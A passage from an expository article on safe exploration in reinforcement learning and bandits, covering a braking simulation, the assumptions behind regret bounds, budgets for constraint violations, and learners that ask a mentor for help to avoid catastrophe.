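Limited information can still be useful when there are many alternatives. In another of Saligrama's simulations, one of eight components has a fault, and the learner can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds before it must act. It then divides its protective effort among the components it has not cleared, and earns a reward per round of one divided by the number of those components. On average, 3.6 components remained uncleared. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner earned 0.39 per round, compared with 0.16 for a controller that protected all eight components and 1 for a controller given the fault's location. The learner's regret is still linear, but it closed 28% of the gap between those two controllers without having to identify the fault.

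### Braking: a safe action that also teaches

Braking gives a positive result because it both keeps the vehicle safe and reveals the unknown braking strength. In each episode, a vehicle starts at distance D from a wall. The learner chooses the entry speed v, which is also the reward, and then brakes as hard as possible. With deceleration a, the vehicle stops within a distance of v²/(2a), so the best safe speed is √(2Da). The learner does not know a, but every stop gives it a noisy measurement of a. Someone then returns the vehicle to the start.

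Saligrama's learner keeps a confidence interval for a and drives as if the lowest value in it were true. As long as the interval contains the true value, the vehicle stops in time. The table follows the paper's simulation settings, with D = 1 metre, a true deceleration of 1, an initial range of 0.5 to 1.5, and noise of 0.3. It uses the paper's interval for 5,000 episodes and assumes the measurements average 1.

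| Stops so far | Deceleration assumed | Entry speed | Loss per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 m/s | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.27 m/s | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 1.37 m/s | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 1.39 m/s | 0.02 |

The losses add up to about 190 over 5,000 episodes, whereas a driver who always assumed 0.5 would lose about 2,070. In general, the width of the interval shrinks as √(log T / t) and the loss is proportional to that width, so total regret is of order √(T log T). If the loss were proportional to the square of the error instead, regret would be of order (log T)².

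Each stop provides about 1.4 nats of information for distinguishing a deceleration of 1 from one of 0.5, and the number of stops is unlimited. The thermal device could provide only 0.5 nats in its whole life. Saligrama's recovery theorem requires experiments that are safe under every plausible model, remain informative, and return the machine to a common state. The unknown quantity must also stay fixed, which would not be true of brakes that wore down with every hard stop.

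Some decision rules are unsafe however much data the learner has. Suppose the learner uses its average measurement instead of the lower end of the interval. The average is too high half the time, so the vehicle hits the wall in half of all episodes, and the chance of at least one collision by the eleventh episode is 82%. More data reduce the speed of impact but not the frequency of collisions.

The theorem covers a single unknown number, for which smaller values are always more cautious. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Even unlimited information does not guarantee success, because the learner may know which policy is best and still have no safe way to switch to it.

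### What the positive theorems assume

The √T results for constrained linear systems avoid the bad case through their assumptions about noise and the initial policy. Hutchinson and colleagues assume that noise disturbs the state in every direction, so the data stay varied. They also start from a known safe policy whose margin leaves room for exploratory inputs. Because the system is stable, the effect of each exploratory input dies away and that room becomes available again, unlike a thermal reserve that never refills.

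Schiffer and Janson explain why the learner needs some initial knowledge of the system. If the coefficients a and b of a one-dimensional system could be any numbers and the noise were Gaussian, every input would break the limits for some values of a and b as soon as the state moved away from zero. Once it has some knowledge of them, the learner can rely on free exploration as long as the noise keeps pushing the state towards a bound. Kitamura and colleagues require a fallback for a similar reason, because without one the first policy the learner tries might violate the constraint.

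Luo and colleagues assume an accurate initial model, so the learner already has much of the necessary information before regret and violations are counted. For the thermal device, collecting 18.4 nats in advance would take 37 full commands, and a worn device has enough reserve for only one.

Their method also restarts the system before every episode, as do LC³ and SOOPER. If a restart refilled the thermal reserve, each episode could supply another 0.5 nats, and 37 cautious episodes would be enough. But returning a robot to its starting position doesn't repair a worn gearbox, so a restart rules out the bad case only if it restores whatever the experiments use up.

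The choice of comparator can also hide the problem. ActSafe is compared only with policies that its expansion steps can reach. On the legged robot with a margin of 0.5, those policies would be limited to walking, so a learner that walked forever would count as optimal.

### What a budget for violations would buy

A learner that may exceed its limits by a small total amount can explore where a strictly safe one cannot. In Sridharan and Yoo's example where zero is the only certified input, it could try any input that might be safe. It would earn the reward if the input was safe and learn something about the constraint if it wasn't. They prove that this approach has the same regret guarantee as a learner that already knows which inputs might be safe. For linear constraints, the total violation grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem allows safe steps to offset unsafe ones, but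 the proof bounds each violation separately, so the result also holds without offsetting.

In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) obtain even lower regret in problems without a state. Their learner is optimistic about both reward and safety and needs no initial safe set. Under mild conditions, its regret grows only as (log T)², while its total violation grows as √T. Over a million rounds, that violation averages about 0.001 per round, ignoring constants. They also prove that no algorithm can keep both regret and total violation below order √T on every problem, even when the alternatives to the best choice are clearly worse or clearly unsafe. However, if violations below a fixed tolerance do not count, both grow only as (log T)².

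Such a tolerance suits one of their examples, a drug trial in which slightly exceeding a limit on side effects makes little difference to a patient. It helps less when violations accumulate. For the thermal device, a fixed overrun of 1 would raise the available information from 0.5 to 1 nat, and regret would remain linear. Reaching 18.4 nats would take an overrun of about 36, and the required overrun grows with log T. If the first overrun destroys the device, the designer's only option is to accept a higher chance of destruction. Raising that chance from 1% to 10% increases the best possible chance of committing from 9% to 39%.

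A learner can get information from outside help without using up the reserve. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, any algorithm that can ask a mentor what to do either keeps asking or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the total regret and the rate of asking can both fall to zero as the run gets longer. Sublinear regret would be too weak a goal here, because a total that grows slowly can still include a disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the idea to systems where mistakes are permanent. The learner acts alone in situations close to ones the mentor has already advised on and asks for help elsewhere.
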